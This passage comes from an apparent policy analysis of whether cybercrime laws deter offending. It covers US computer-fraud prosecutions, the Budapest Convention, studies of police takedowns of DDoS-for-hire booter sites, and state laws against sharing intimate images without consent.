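Prosecutors choose the category themselves, so the total is not an exact count of charges under the Act and may not match the earlier figures. It seems about right, though, because TRAC's *White Collar Crime Prosecutions for May 2025* found 15 prosecutions that month with the Act as the lead charge, or 180 a year at that rate. The number of cases has evidently changed little in a decade, and *Van Buren* did not cause any obvious collapse. In 2025 computer fraud accounted for about 1 in 315 federal criminal cases.

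The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, according to Insurance Journal (2025). That is about 3,256 complaints for each of the 264 people charged in fiscal 2024. If all 264 were convicted and served three years each, they would spend an average of about eight hours in prison per complaint, and doubling every sentence would raise that to about 16 hours.

This estimate is very rough, with errors in both directions. Many of the complaints involve no break-in. The most common types in 2024 were phishing and spoofing (messages from impostors), extortion and breaches of personal data. Police figures don't solve this problem, because the FBI's *Reported Crimes in Cyberspace* groups hacking with swindles, identity theft and other frauds. On the other hand, many victims of real break-ins never complain, and Berris's earlier edition of *Cybercrime and the Law*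 (2020) notes that many computer crimes may escape detection. If one complaint in ten involved a break-in and victims reported one break-in in ten, the two errors would cancel out, but nobody knows either share.

The number of people charged is also uncertain. If only a third of those charged were strangers to the victim, as in Mayer's data, about 87 outside hackers faced charges in 2024, or one for every 9,900 complaints. But the count omits hackers whom federal prosecutors charged only with wire fraud or identity theft, and everyone prosecuted by states or other countries.

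The most important weakness of comparing charges with complaints to judge deterrence is that one hacker can commit thousands of offences. If, for illustration, each hacker were responsible for 100 of the complaints, there would be about 8,600 hackers, and 264 charges would give each one a 3% chance of prosecution that year. Over ten years at the same rate, the chance would be about 27%. A career hacker may therefore face a substantial risk, even though someone who hacks once faces almost none. The published figures aren't enough to calculate the career hacker's risk.

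### Why there is no before-and-after test

An interrupted time series needs counts from before the law, and nobody was counting break-ins before 1986. The 1984 law required the Attorney General to report to Congress annually for three years, but only on prosecutions, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* (2014). The FBI's complaint center did not open until 2000.

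Earlier figures might not have helped much, because computing changed so much afterward. The share of American households with a computer rose from 8% in 1984 to 92% in 2018. With more than ten times as many households to attack, nearly all of them reachable through the internet, hacking would have grown enormously under almost any law. One critic whom Mayer cites wrote in 2003 that nineteen years of the Act had "done little to slow the growth of computer crime". Computer crime did grow, but the critic's claim doesn't account for how much it would have grown without the Act.

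State laws once offered a better opportunity to measure the effect of legislation, because states passed their computer crime laws at different times, and Vermont was the last, in 1999. With yearly counts of break-ins for each state, researchers could have used difference-in-differences to compare states that had passed a law with states that had not yet. But hackers can attack computers in other states, which would have made the comparison less reliable.

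England and Wales have a partial substitute. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 made unauthorised access to a computer a crime. Since 2017, the Crime Survey for England and Wales, a large government household survey, has published annual estimates of computer misuse, which covers hacking and viruses. The estimates include incidents that victims never reported.

The estimates have ranged from well under one million incidents a year to nearly two million, while only dozens of people a year have faced prosecution with the 1990 Act as the main charge. One million incidents and 50 prosecutions would mean one prosecution for every 20,000 incidents. This ratio is better evidence than the American one because the survey separates computer misuse from fraud. But the survey leaves out attacks on businesses, and, as with the American ratio, one offender can have many victims.

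The survey began 27 years after the law, so it can't show whether the law reduced hacking. Estimated incidents fell by about half between 2017 and 2020, then rose steeply during the pandemic, though Parliament had made no major change to the Act and prosecutions remained rare. The pandemic figures came from telephone interviews, which makes them harder to compare with earlier ones. Because the total can change this much without a major change in the law, the survey would detect the effect of a future change only if it were large.

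### Did the Act discourage security research?

Some critics think the Act made computers less safe. Independent researchers look for flaws, often without companies' permission, so that the companies can fix them before criminals find them. If fear of the Act stops these researchers, more flaws go unfixed.

The evidence that the Act discourages security research is mostly a series of cases. Sony used computer crime law against a young researcher who had examined its PlayStation 3, and Boston's transit authority used it to stop MIT students from presenting flaws in its fare system. NACDL's *CFAA Cases* describes the best-known criminal case, in which Andrew Auernheimer found a flaw in an AT&T website and gathered iPad customers' email addresses. A jury convicted him, but an appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. In 2013 a group of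 security experts told Congress that the Act "threatens and chills" valuable research.

The Justice Department replied that it had no interest in prosecuting harmless acts. Mayer found that prosecutors rarely charge researchers, journalists or ordinary users, but that all three groups believe they are at risk. Mayer recommended a formal promise not to charge these groups, and researchers received one in 2022. Few of the suits in the civil data were obviously against researchers. Only six of the 325 filings concerned reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to see how it works.

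Low case counts don't refute the critics, because researchers who abandon a project out of fear or give in to a lawyer's letter never appear in court. But a handful of notorious cases doesn't show how much research was lost either. A better test would compare how the number of flaws reported by American researchers changed after the 2022 policy with how it changed in countries whose rules stayed the same. The result would be hard to interpret, because *Van Buren* was decided only a year before the policy and programs that pay researchers for finding flaws have spread.

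### Whom the Act could deter

The risk of punishment varies widely among offenders. An employee who copies a customer list leaves a login record in their own name, is within reach of an American court and has a job to lose. If the Act deters anyone, it probably deters people like this, although a contract or the prospect of dismissal might have stopped many of them anyway. After *Van Buren*, the Act no longer covers some of these employees.

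A skilled hacker who is a stranger to the victim is much harder to catch. About a quarter of the charges in Mayer's figures did not lead to a conviction, and Mayer thinks most of the defendants in those cases were unidentifiable or abroad. Prosecutors indicted Chinese military officers in 2014 and hackers working for Iran's Revolutionary Guard in 2016, with almost no prospect of bringing any of them to trial. Foreign governments order some of these attacks and protect the people who carry them out, so longer American sentences change little for those hackers.

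Prison sentences roughly tripled in length over the decade before Mayer's study, but most convicted defendants received no prison time. Criminologists expect this kind of change, longer sentences for a minority of those convicted, to deter crime least.

Without the Act, prosecutors would have had trouble charging many people who got past a technical barrier or disrupted a system. Of the defendants who did so, 58% faced charges under the Act alone, and Mayer found no lesser federal crime that would generally have covered what they did. Prison also takes hackers offline for a time, as it does spammers.

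The Act did not stop hacking from growing, and because the odds of prosecution are low, it is unlikely to have deterred many skilled hackers with no connection to their victims. But nobody has measured how much hacking there would have been without it. Comparisons between countries that increased enforcement at different times are more likely to detect deterrence than the American figures are.

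## The cybercrime treaty, police takedowns and denial-of-service attacks

The best evidence on whether enforcement reduces computer crime comes from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. Researchers can count these attacks with their own sensors instead of relying on victims to report them. Governments have also stepped up enforcement at different times in different countries, which allows comparisons that the American hacking figures don't.

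### How the Budapest Convention works

The Convention on Cybercrime, the first international treaty on computer crime, opened for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, drew it up with help from the United States, Canada and Japan. Countries that join must outlaw a common list of acts, including breaking into computers, damaging data and disrupting systems. The treaty uses technology-neutral language so that it also covers new methods, according to the Council of Europe's guidance on denial-of-service attacks.

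Members also have to help each other investigate. If someone in Romania uses a rented server in Estonia to attack a bank in Norway, the Norwegian police can ask Estonia to preserve the server's records and then formally request them. The common list of offences helps because many countries assist foreign police only if the act is also a crime under their own law.

A country that signs the treaty states its intention to join, but the treaty binds it only after it ratifies, usually with its parliament's approval. When it ratifies, it can enter reservations, formal statements that limit some of its duties. The treaty took effect among its first few members in July 2004, and Rwanda became the 78th member in 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025). Because countries joined in different years, researchers can compare changes in attacks on new members with changes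 in attacks on countries that had not joined.

### Attacks on member countries

Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, made this comparison for 106 countries, using 177 days of data from 2004 to 2008. They inferred the attacks from stray internet traffic. Many attackers forge the return addresses on the traffic they send, often at random, so the victim's computer sends replies to addresses across the internet. A sensor that watches a large block of unused addresses will catch some of these replies, each of which shows the victim's address. If the block contains 1 in 256 of all addresses and a victim sends 100,000 replies, about 390 will land there.

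This method misses attacks that use real return addresses or bounce traffic off other servers. If attackers who targeted member countries switched to those kinds of attack sooner than other attackers did, the data would show a fall that had not happened.

The treaty came into force in 23 of the 106 countries. The researchers counted victims per internet host in each country and adjusted for fixed differences between countries, worldwide daily swings, national trends, and factors such as income and the number of internet users. They estimated that the treaty cut attacks by at least 11.8%, which HKUST says is equivalent to 96 fewer victims per country per day. The researchers call this the effect of "enforcing" the treaty, but they measured whether it was in force, not what the police did.

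The effect seemed to depend on cooperation. Attacks did not decline in the 12 countries that had joined the treaty with reservations, but they fell by up to 68.7% in countries without reservations. A fall that large is probably far from typical. If attacks did not change in the 12 countries, an average fall of 11.8% across all 23 would imply a fall of about 25% in the other 11.

One reservation, about preserving stored data for other countries, was associated with more attacks. The researchers conclude that attackers worry about international cooperation. But Article 29 of the treaty allows this reservation only for offences outside the treaty's list, and disrupting a computer system is on the list. Members with the reservation therefore still had to preserve data in denial-of-service cases. These countries may instead have been less willing to cooperate in general, or may have differed in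 some unrelated way.

Attacks on countries outside the treaty increased, and HKUST attributes this to attackers moving away from members. The pattern of network connections supports that explanation, because having a larger share of connections to member countries was associated with more attacks on non-members but fewer on members.

This displacement also inflates the estimated benefit, because the non-members are the comparison group. If 6% of attacks moved from members to an equally large group of non-members, the comparison would show a fall of about 11%, even though the total had not changed. A newer United Nations treaty might reach some of the countries outside the Budapest system. In Hanoi in October 2025, 69 states signed it within two days, but the United States, Canada and New Zealand did not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dispatch from Hanoi*.

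### Do members differ in other ways?

Governments choose whether to join the treaty, and those that join may already be doing more about computer crime. From 2004 to 2008, 20 of the 23 members introduced domestic cybercrime laws, compared with 46 of the 83 non-members. The members probably introduced some of these laws because the treaty requires them. Hui and colleagues adjusted for the number of domestic laws, but nobody has comparable figures for police budgets or companies' spending on security.

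In a narrower comparison of only the 23 members, which joined the treaty at different times, joining was associated with a 16% fall in attacks. Among 41 members of the Council of Europe, which are more alike than the countries in the full sample, the fall was 13%. These results make it less likely that the main estimate only reflects differences between European countries and the rest of the world.

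Another test compared countries where the treaty took effect in 2006 with non-members, and found a 44% fall. Based on the researchers' own counts, only about two of the 78 countries in this test seem to have been new members, so a change in one country's internet industry could have produced much of the result.

The timing is harder to interpret. In 2004, attacks on members were 28% higher than the model predicted they would have been without the treaty. They were about the same as predicted in 2005, and between 22% and 34% lower in each of the next three years. The effect of cooperation could well grow as more countries join and police learn to use the system. But the first members were mostly small countries in eastern and southeastern Europe, and they may have joined during an unusually bad period that would have passed anyway.

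The main regression compares later members with earlier ones, which is the problem Baker and colleagues describe. If the treaty's effect grew over time, this would make the treaty look weaker than it was. Hui and colleagues also compared each year of membership separately with observations where the treaty was not in force. The estimated fall was 19% in the first year, 24% in the second, 38% in the third and 67% in the fourth. Only countries that had joined by 2005 could reach a fourth year before the data ended, so part of the increase may come from differences in which countries were included each year.

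The researchers collected posts from hacker forums, and some of the posters did think about jurisdiction. One advised using a proxy, a computer that relays traffic, in a different country, because its owner would not have to hand over records. Another wrote, "No one ever gets caught so it doesn't matter." The posts show that some attackers knew about the gaps the treaty was meant to close, but not how many changed their plans.

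### News of arrests and sentences

Most attackers probably don't notice when a country ratifies a treaty, but they may read about a hacker going to jail. Png and Wang collected 49 news reports of enforcement against hackers in eight countries during 2005 and 2006. They took attack counts from the Internet Storm Center, which gathers records from firewalls and other security systems and sorts them by the location of the sending computer.

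For each country, they used 68 days of data from 2004 to predict attacks from the unemployment rate and the number of newly published software flaws. They compared the prediction with the actual number of attacks in the 15-day window starting a week before each report. In Canada, there were on average 2.2 million fewer attacks per window than predicted. Because of gaps in the data, each window had an average of 11 days of data, so the shortfall was about 200,000 attacks a day, or 19% of Canada's daily average.

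They found a shortfall in all eight countries, ranging from 10% in the United States to 85% in Spain, with an average of 36%. That average gives Spain's two reports the same weight as the 17 from the United States. Weighting each report equally lowers the average to about 26%.

The study has no comparison group. Its predictions rest on 2004 data and all the reports came later, so anything that reduced recorded attacks after 2004 would look like deterrence in every country. The windows also overlap, with five American reports between 6 and 16 May 2006, so the 49 reports are not 49 independent tests. Some are also doubtful examples of enforcement, such as a report of a Canadian student's 30-day suspension from school.

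When Png and Wang extended the window by a week, the total shortfall shrank in five countries. In the United States it fell from 9.4 million attacks to 5.5 million. Attacks in those countries therefore exceeded the prediction in the added week, so some attackers may have postponed their attacks instead of giving them up. In Spain and the Netherlands the shortfall kept growing, and the researchers had no good explanation for the difference.

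A 2008 follow-up by Png, Wang and another colleague reached a different conclusion. According to the summary by Wang and Kim (2009) in *Cyber Attacks*, enforcement had no significant deterrent effect at home, but American enforcement substantially increased attacks from other countries. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which attacks from China fell after Chinese enforcement. Several of the Chinese and American reports date from the same weeks of April and May 2006, when attacks from China should have risen if the later result is right.

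The later result deserves more weight because it accounts for enforcement abroad. However, attackers may not be in the same country as the computers they use. An American who starts using infected computers in Brazil will appear as one fewer attacker in the United States and one more in Brazil. Part of the increase abroad could therefore come from the same people hiding their location better.

If attackers respond to enforcement in one country by launching attacks from another, an agreement between countries should work better than separate prosecutions. Wang and Kim tested this with attacks originating in 62 countries from 2003 to 2007, and found that signing the Convention on Cybercrime was associated with a fall of about 16% to 25% in attacks. Ratification, which creates the duty to cooperate, had no significant effect. The researchers attribute this to the small number of countries that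 had ratified.

Signing alone gives police no new powers, so the result may reflect what else the signatories had in common. Thirty countries signed on the opening day, before the data begin, so only about a dozen later signatories could show a change. The study also measures each country's share of all attacks, which can fall just because attacks from elsewhere rise. This matters because internet use was spreading quickly, and *What drives cybercrime?*, a study of denial-of-service attacks, predicts that the most effective networks of infected computers will be in countries with many users and fast connections.

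### Websites that sell attacks

Websites called booters sell denial-of-service attacks by subscription, usually for $10 to $20 a month, so customers need no technical skill. Many customers are young people trying to knock opponents out of online games. Running or using a booter is illegal in most countries. Booters often send small requests to badly configured servers with the victim's address as the return address, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers run decoys of these servers, called honeypots, to record who is being attacked.

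Collier, Thomas and colleagues used these records in *Booting the Booters* to study police actions between June 2016 and April 2019. They modeled weekly attacks with a rising trend and seasonal changes, looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions, and matched those periods to events. The ranges below come from their coefficients.

| Event | Estimated fall | 95% range | Duration |
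|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 25–35% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a young man over the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 15–32% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators (April 2018) | 21% | 12–30% | 3 weeks |
| An American court sentences a creator of the Mirai botnet (October 2018) | 40% | 34–46% | 8 weeks |
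| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 27–37% | 10 weeks |

The ranges are too narrow, because the researchers found the drops in the data before looking for explanations. The effects of some events are also hard to separate. In December 2016, while the HackForums effect was still under way, police in several countries arrested 34 booter users and cautioned 101 suspects. The eight weeks after the Mirai sentencing run up to the FBI's seizures, so attacks were already well below trend when the FBI acted.

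That timing may help explain a disagreement over the FBI operation. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) used traffic records from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It found an immediate drop in traffic to the servers booters exploit, but no significant change in traffic to victims or in the number of attacks. Collier and colleagues note that the study covered only October 2018 to January 2019 and so did not account for seasonal patterns. Most of its "before" period also fell after the Mirai sentencing, when attacks were already unusually low, which would make a further drop harder to see.

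Results from individual countries give some evidence that police action affected the number of attacks. After police seized Webstresser, attacks fell by 24% in the United States and 29% in Germany, but did not change significantly in Russia. In the Netherlands, whose police led the operation, attacks rose by 146% for four weeks, probably in revenge. The researchers found no consistent effect from sentencing, and noted that other events could explain the fall after the Mirai case.

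HackForums and PayPal were both gatekeepers for booters. Booters advertised on HackForums, and customers compared them there. The forum's owner closed the booter section after a phone call from an FBI agent. When PayPal closed booters' accounts, only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite.

### Warning adverts

Search adverts, the cheapest measure, may have had one of the longest effects. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks in Britain and the United States, setting both countries to 100 in June 2016. The slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. The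 British slope therefore fell by 4.8 relative to the American one.

British attacks began growing again a few months after the adverts stopped. The researchers think the campaign mostly discouraged new customers, many of whom believed booters were legal. That would fit the criminologists' point that a law can't deter people who don't know about it.

The comparison includes only one country with adverts, and the two trends already differed before the campaign. The campaign also began within days of the British vDOS sentence, which could have frightened the same people. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS‐attacks* later extended the comparison to several countries. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes its results as mixed and short-term.

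### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

Vu and colleagues studied a larger operation by the FBI and British and Dutch police. On 14 December 2022 they seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. British police also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized another 13 domains.

Of the 48 booters, 25 returned under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. Their new sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. But the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds, and new booters appeared. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% and recovered in about six weeks. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, adds that attacks sometimes rose above their earlier level.

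Much of this brief fall may be due to Christmas. Vu and colleagues also estimated the change around Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable operation. The table converts their coefficients to percentages.

| Source of attack counts | December 2022, with seizures | Christmas 2021, without |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
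| NETSCOUT, a security company (UDP attacks, the kind most typical of booters) | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own published totals | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

In the Hopscotch and NETSCOUT data, attacks fell about as much in the year without seizures as in 2022. The AmpPot data, in which the two years differ sharply, provide the strongest evidence that the seizures had an effect. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the 2022 fall as an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

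Collier's earlier estimates have the same weakness. Their data include three Christmases, each within a period the model attributes to one of the events in the first table, so the model had no ordinary Christmas from which to estimate how attacks normally change at that time of year.

The May 2023 seizures had no clear effect. All 11 booters returned, half of them within 42 hours. The honeypot estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial change, but booters' own totals suggest an effect between a 9% fall and a 9% rise. The operators had learned to recover quickly. Among the nine booters that police had seized both times, the median time between registering a new domain and reopening was an hour. Operators were also relying less on American companies. The share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88% in December 2022 to 69% in May, although the May figure covers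 only 13 domains. American seizure orders don't directly reach domains registered abroad, so help from foreign police becomes more important.

Almost none of these changes would show up in prosecution counts. The FBI's three arrests in December 2018 would add less than 2% to the federal computer fraud cases in a typical year, yet attacks fell by as much as a third. The British adverts required no prosecutions. Case counts also don't measure whether attacks move abroad or a market recovers after six weeks.

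A 30% fall in attacks that lasts six weeks prevents only about 3.5% of a year's attacks. Over the four years between the FBI's 2018 and 2022 operations, it would prevent less than 1%. Police would need almost nine equally effective operations a year to keep attacks 30% lower, and the weak result in May 2023 suggests that repeated seizures may lose their effect. In December 2024 police seized another 27 booters and identified 300 users for further action, but Vu and colleagues' attack data end in June 2023.

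## Laws against sharing intimate images without consent

Between 2013 and 2021, almost every American state made it a crime to share intimate images without consent, but nobody was counting victims year by year. Such sharing is hard to measure because someone may forward a nude photo to only a few friends, and the person in it may never find out. The evidence on whether the laws reduced it is therefore much weaker than the evidence on denial-of-service attacks, which flood websites with traffic that researchers can record with their own sensors.

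### How the laws spread and how they differ

Before Holly Jacobs, a victim, founded the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), only New Jersey, Alaska and Texas had criminal laws that prosecutors could apply directly to sharing intimate images without consent, according to *Drafting an Effective "Revenge Porn" Law* (Franks, 2021). Franks, a law professor and CCRI's president, wrote the first model statute, and the group advised drafters in most of the states that followed. By 2019, 41 states had a law. Franks counted 48 in October 2021, including two where the governor had yet to sign. Massachusetts became the 49th in 2024 (NBC10 Boston, *Gov. Healey signs Mass. revenge porn bill into law Thursday*), and South Carolina became the 50th in May 2025. Congress's first law on the subject, enacted in March 2022, lets victims sue in federal court (Ballotpedia, *Nonconsensual pornography (revenge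 porn) laws in the United States*).

The laws cover quite different conduct. The table draws on Franks's model law and on the review of state statutes in *The Psychology of Nonconsensual Porn* (Eaton and McGlynn, 2020).

| Element | Narrower laws | Broader laws |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | The sharer meant to harm, humiliate or harass the person shown | The sharer knew of the risk that the person had not consented, and ignored it |
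| Identity | Viewers can recognize the person from the image itself | A name or other detail posted with the image is enough (Illinois) |
| Means of sharing | Internet posts only (Maryland, as of 2019) | Text messages, emails and prints as well |
| Origin of the image | Images taken without consent | Selfies and other images that the person chose to share with someone |
| Result | Prosecutors must prove emotional distress or other harm (North Dakota) | No proof of harm needed |

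In 2020 just over half of the state laws required a motive to harm. *Automating Harm* (McRho, 2026) compared the statutes of all 50 states in May 2026 and found that the requirement was still common.

Many states treat the offence as a misdemeanor. In South Carolina, the penalty depends on intent. Sharing an image to cause harm is a felony, with up to five years in prison for a first offence and one to ten years for a second (South Carolina Governor's Office). Without that intent, a first offence is a misdemeanor with up to one year in prison (South Carolina Public Radio, 2025).

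Some states, including Illinois and New York, also let victims sue the person who shared the image, but others do not, according to a list kept by C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims. These lawsuits are more likely to succeed than lawsuits against robocallers, because the victim often knows who had the image. However, Franks warns that victims can spend thousands of dollars pursuing judgments they never collect.

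### Why motive matters

In a CCRI survey, most people who admitted sharing a sexually explicit image without consent said they hadn't meant to hurt the person, although the name "revenge porn" suggests a bitter former partner. For *2017 Nationwide Online Study of Nonconsensual Porn Victimization and Perpetration*, Eaton, Jacobs and Ruvalcaba (2017) recruited 3,044 American adults through Facebook advertisements between November 2016 and March 2017. Of these, 159 (5.2%) admitted to having knowingly shared such an image without consent. Among those 159, 126 (79%) chose the answer that they were just sharing it with friends and "didn't intend to hurt the person". Only 12% said they had been upset with the person or wanted to harm them, and nobody chose money or extortion.

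If the answers are accurate, a law that requires a motive to harm covers about one sharer in eight, so most of the conduct would stay legal even if a state enforced the law perfectly.

The 79% figure probably overstates how harmless the motives were. The answer combined sharing with friends and meaning no harm, so people who had sent an image to friends could choose it whatever their motive. People are also reluctant to admit malice or blackmail. The sample was small and came from Facebook users, 39% of whom were in college. CCRI campaigns against motive requirements, so it had an interest in the finding, although its researchers published the wording of the question and the full breakdown of answers.

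Posting a former partner's photo on a public website with her name and employer can do far more damage than showing it to two friends. Laws limited to malicious sharing may therefore cover only an eighth of sharers but much more than an eighth of the damage, though nobody has estimated how much.

Eaton and McGlynn object to motive requirements because the victim's injury does not depend on the sharer's reasons. Victims in the 75 interviews they cite described constant fear that the images would resurface or reach someone new. Motive requirements can also protect sharers who did mean harm, because prosecutors have to prove the sharer's motive. Research in Britain found that a similar requirement hindered prosecutions. *Dark Triad Traits, Sex, and Social Desirability*, a study of British students, notes that England and Wales have since dropped it from the basic offence.

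A motive requirement may also weaken deterrence. Someone who forwards a photo for amusement probably doesn't think of it as a crime, and in many states it isn't one. Publicity for a law that covers careless sharing could discourage such people, as the British adverts seem to have discouraged booter customers.

In other respects these offenders should be easier to deter than hackers or spammers. Many are friends, partners or former partners of the victim, so police know whom to investigate first, and offenders would lose standing among people they know if convicted. Deterrence theory therefore predicts that laws will have a larger effect on this offense than on most online harms.

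### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have measured victimization before and after one of these laws took effect, or compared victimization trends in states with and without one. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Legislation Combating Digital Non-consensual Sexually Explicit Image Distribution* (Cole and Cole, 2022) analyzed the content of court cases, so its data can show which statutes prosecutors used but not how many people became victims.

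Official and academic evaluations abroad have also focused on how the justice system applies the law. In Sweden, *Invasive photography* (Tollin and Gavanas, 2019) examined how the justice system handled a related offence, taking intrusive pictures of people. *The Enforcement of Intimate Image Offences and the Effectiveness of Victim Services* (Hung, 2026) drew on interviews with 20 frontline professionals in Taiwan and found that fragmented laws and procedural obstacles limited enforcement. Interviews like these can explain why a law might fail, but they can't show whether the number of victims changed.

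States adopted their laws in different years, so researchers could have used difference-in-differences to estimate the laws' effects. *Anti-Bullying Laws and Suicidal Behaviors among Teenagers* used this method and found that state anti-bullying laws reduced bullying and depression, and lowered the suicide rate among girls aged 14 to 18 by 13–16%. That study drew on regular school surveys and death records covering many states over many years, but no comparable source counts people whose intimate images were shared without consent.

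Existing surveys can't show whether these laws reduced the sharing of intimate images without consent, because most ask whether people have ever been victims. Suppose 8% of a state's adults have been victims when its law takes effect, and the law immediately stops all new cases. A survey a year later will still find about 8%, because those victims will still answer yes. Only a question about the previous twelve months could detect the fall quickly.

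Recent cases are rare enough to require very large samples. *Victimization as a Result of Non-Consensual Dissemination of Sexting and Psychopathology Correlates* found that 3.14% of its sample had been victims in the past year, and the rate for adults of all ages is probably lower. Suppose the true rate is 2% and a survey questions 2,000 people in one state. It will find about 40 victims, with a margin of error of

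1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000) ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 percentage points. If the law cuts victimization by a fifth, the rate falls by 0.4 points to 1.6%, which is less than the margin of error. The comparison is even harder in practice because the surveys before and after the law each have their own error. Together these give a margin of about 0.8 points, so the rate would have to fall by around 40% before the survey could reliably tell the change from chance.

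Pooling states would solve much of this problem. If a survey compared 25 states that passed a law with 25 that did not, and questioned 2,000 people in each state before and after, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' changes would be about 0.24 points. That is small enough to detect a fall of 0.4 points, although differences in the states' underlying trends would widen the margin. Such a study would have required 200,000 interviews and would have had to start around 2013.

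Every state now has a law, so researchers can no longer compare current rates in states with and without one. They could still compare states that drop a motive requirement with states that keep one. They could also ask people when an image of them was first shared and where they lived at the time, then use the answers to reconstruct rates for earlier years. But memories are unreliable, and many victims learn of the sharing long afterward or never.

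### What the surveys count

The existing surveys used different questions, so their results can't be compared to show a trend. For *Nonconsensual image sharing*, Lenhart and colleagues (2016) interviewed a nationally representative sample in the United States by phone. The Australian figures come from eSafety's *Image based abuse national survey summary report* (2017). The Classification Office's *Online abuse and harassment of women and girls* describes a survey of three countries. For *Prevalence and risk factors for nonconsensual distribution of intimate images*, Brighi, Amadori and colleagues (2023) recruited young Italians online.

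| Place and date | People questioned | What counted | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 | 3,002 internet users aged 15 or over | Posting images, or threatening to, in order to harm or embarrass | 4% |
| United States, 2016–17 | 3,044 adult Facebook users | Any sharing without consent | 8% |
| Australia, 2017 | Women aged 18 to 45 | A nude or sexual image shared without consent | 20% |
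| Britain, Australia and New Zealand, 2019 | 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 | Any form of image-based sexual abuse, including taking images and making threats | 37.7% |
| Italy, published 2023 | 2,047 young adults who volunteered | Distribution of images without consent | 3.3% |

The two American surveys took place less than a year apart, but their figures of 4% and 8% are not directly comparable. The first left out sharing without malice, which the second survey's results suggest is most nonconsensual sharing. The second recruited people who chose to click on an advertisement about sharing nude images. Different definitions also account for much of the variation between countries. The Woodhull Foundation, an American advocacy group, cites victimization rates of 1% among adults, 6% among adolescents and 32% among young adults in its review of this kind of research.

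The survey of three countries used the same questions in each and found similar rates, even though their laws differed. This does not show that the laws had no effect, because the survey was conducted only once, after many of the laws had passed, and covered experiences over respondents' whole lives.

The American surveys include far too few people from each state to compare states. Eaton and colleagues sampled states in proportion to their population, so Illinois, which has what Franks considers the strongest law in the country, supplied about 120 people. If 8% were victims, that would be about ten people, so a few more or fewer cases could change the result.

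### Police records and calls for help

A more basic problem than low reporting is that police have no figures for the offence from before each law created it. Japan passed its law in 2014, England and Wales made sharing private sexual images a specific offence in 2015, and Scotland's law took effect in 2017. In each place the count started at zero and rose as victims and officers learned about the offence, which would have happened whether the abuse was growing or shrinking.

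Later changes to the law also make recorded offences hard to compare over time. When England and Wales stopped requiring proof that the sharer meant to cause distress, conduct that had been legal became a crime, so the police could record more offences even if nobody behaved differently.

Figures that police forces in England and Wales disclosed for 2019 to mid-2022 suggest that only about 4% of recorded intimate-image offences led to a charge. If one victim in ten reports the abuse, there is about one charge for every 250 incidents, so offenders are unlikely to be punished even when the victim can name them.

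The charge rate can also fall while enforcement increases. If police bring 100 charges from 1,000 reports in one year, and a publicity campaign then doubles the reports while charges rise to 120, the rate drops from 10% to 6% even though more offenders are in court. Conviction rates can also mislead, because prosecutors who take only the strongest cases will win most of them.

Victims probably report only a small share of cases, and that share probably depends on the law. According to Eaton and McGlynn, victims tend not to seek help because others blame them for having taken or sent the image. In a Canadian study they cite, based on interviews with 70 police officers and two focus groups, officers often did not see this kind of sharing as sexual violence. A law that changes those attitudes could raise police counts even if the abuse did not grow.

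The same ambiguity affects referrals to Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, which rose 106% between 2022 and 2023, according to *Judgement Differences of Types of Image-Based Sexual Harassment and Abuse*. If the number of incidents stayed constant, the share of victims who contacted the helpline must have roughly doubled, for example from 5% to just over 10%. That is possible in a year of heavy publicity. In March 2023 a court jailed the reality television contestant Stephen Bear for sharing a sex video of a former partner, Georgia Harrison, who had spoken publicly about the case. The increase could equally reflect more abuse, or more of the blackmail that helplines also deal with.

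Helpline figures alone can't show that illegal activity is rising by double digits each year, though *New US law emerges to fight "revenge porn"* (Panton, 2025) uses the British helpline as an example of such a rise. The figures also can't show that the 2015 offence failed, since it had been in force for eight years before the jump and nobody knows how many people would have called without it.

### Free-speech objections

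The laws punish people for sharing real images that they often obtained legally, and the First Amendment makes American courts suspicious of laws that restrict speech based on its content. A badly drafted law could apply to a witness who photographs a man exposing himself in a park, or a newspaper that publishes evidence of a politician's misconduct. The American Civil Liberties Union and other free-speech groups called for narrower laws. One way to narrow them was to require proof that the person sharing the image intended harm.

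Franks's model law narrows the offence differently. It exempts images of people who voluntarily exposed themselves in public or commercial settings, and disclosures in the public interest, such as reporting a crime. It also requires the sharer to have known there was a risk that the person had not consented. *But, I Didn't Mean to Hurt You* (Foley, 2021) argues that the First Amendment does not require proof of intent to harm.

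The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the state's law in 2019, in a case against Bethany Austin. Austin had found intimate messages between her fiancé and another woman. After the engagement ended, she sent his relatives a letter giving her side of the story and enclosed nude photos of the woman. Austin argued that the law was too broad because it did not require malice. The court treated the law as a protection of privacy, comparable to rules against disclosing medical records.

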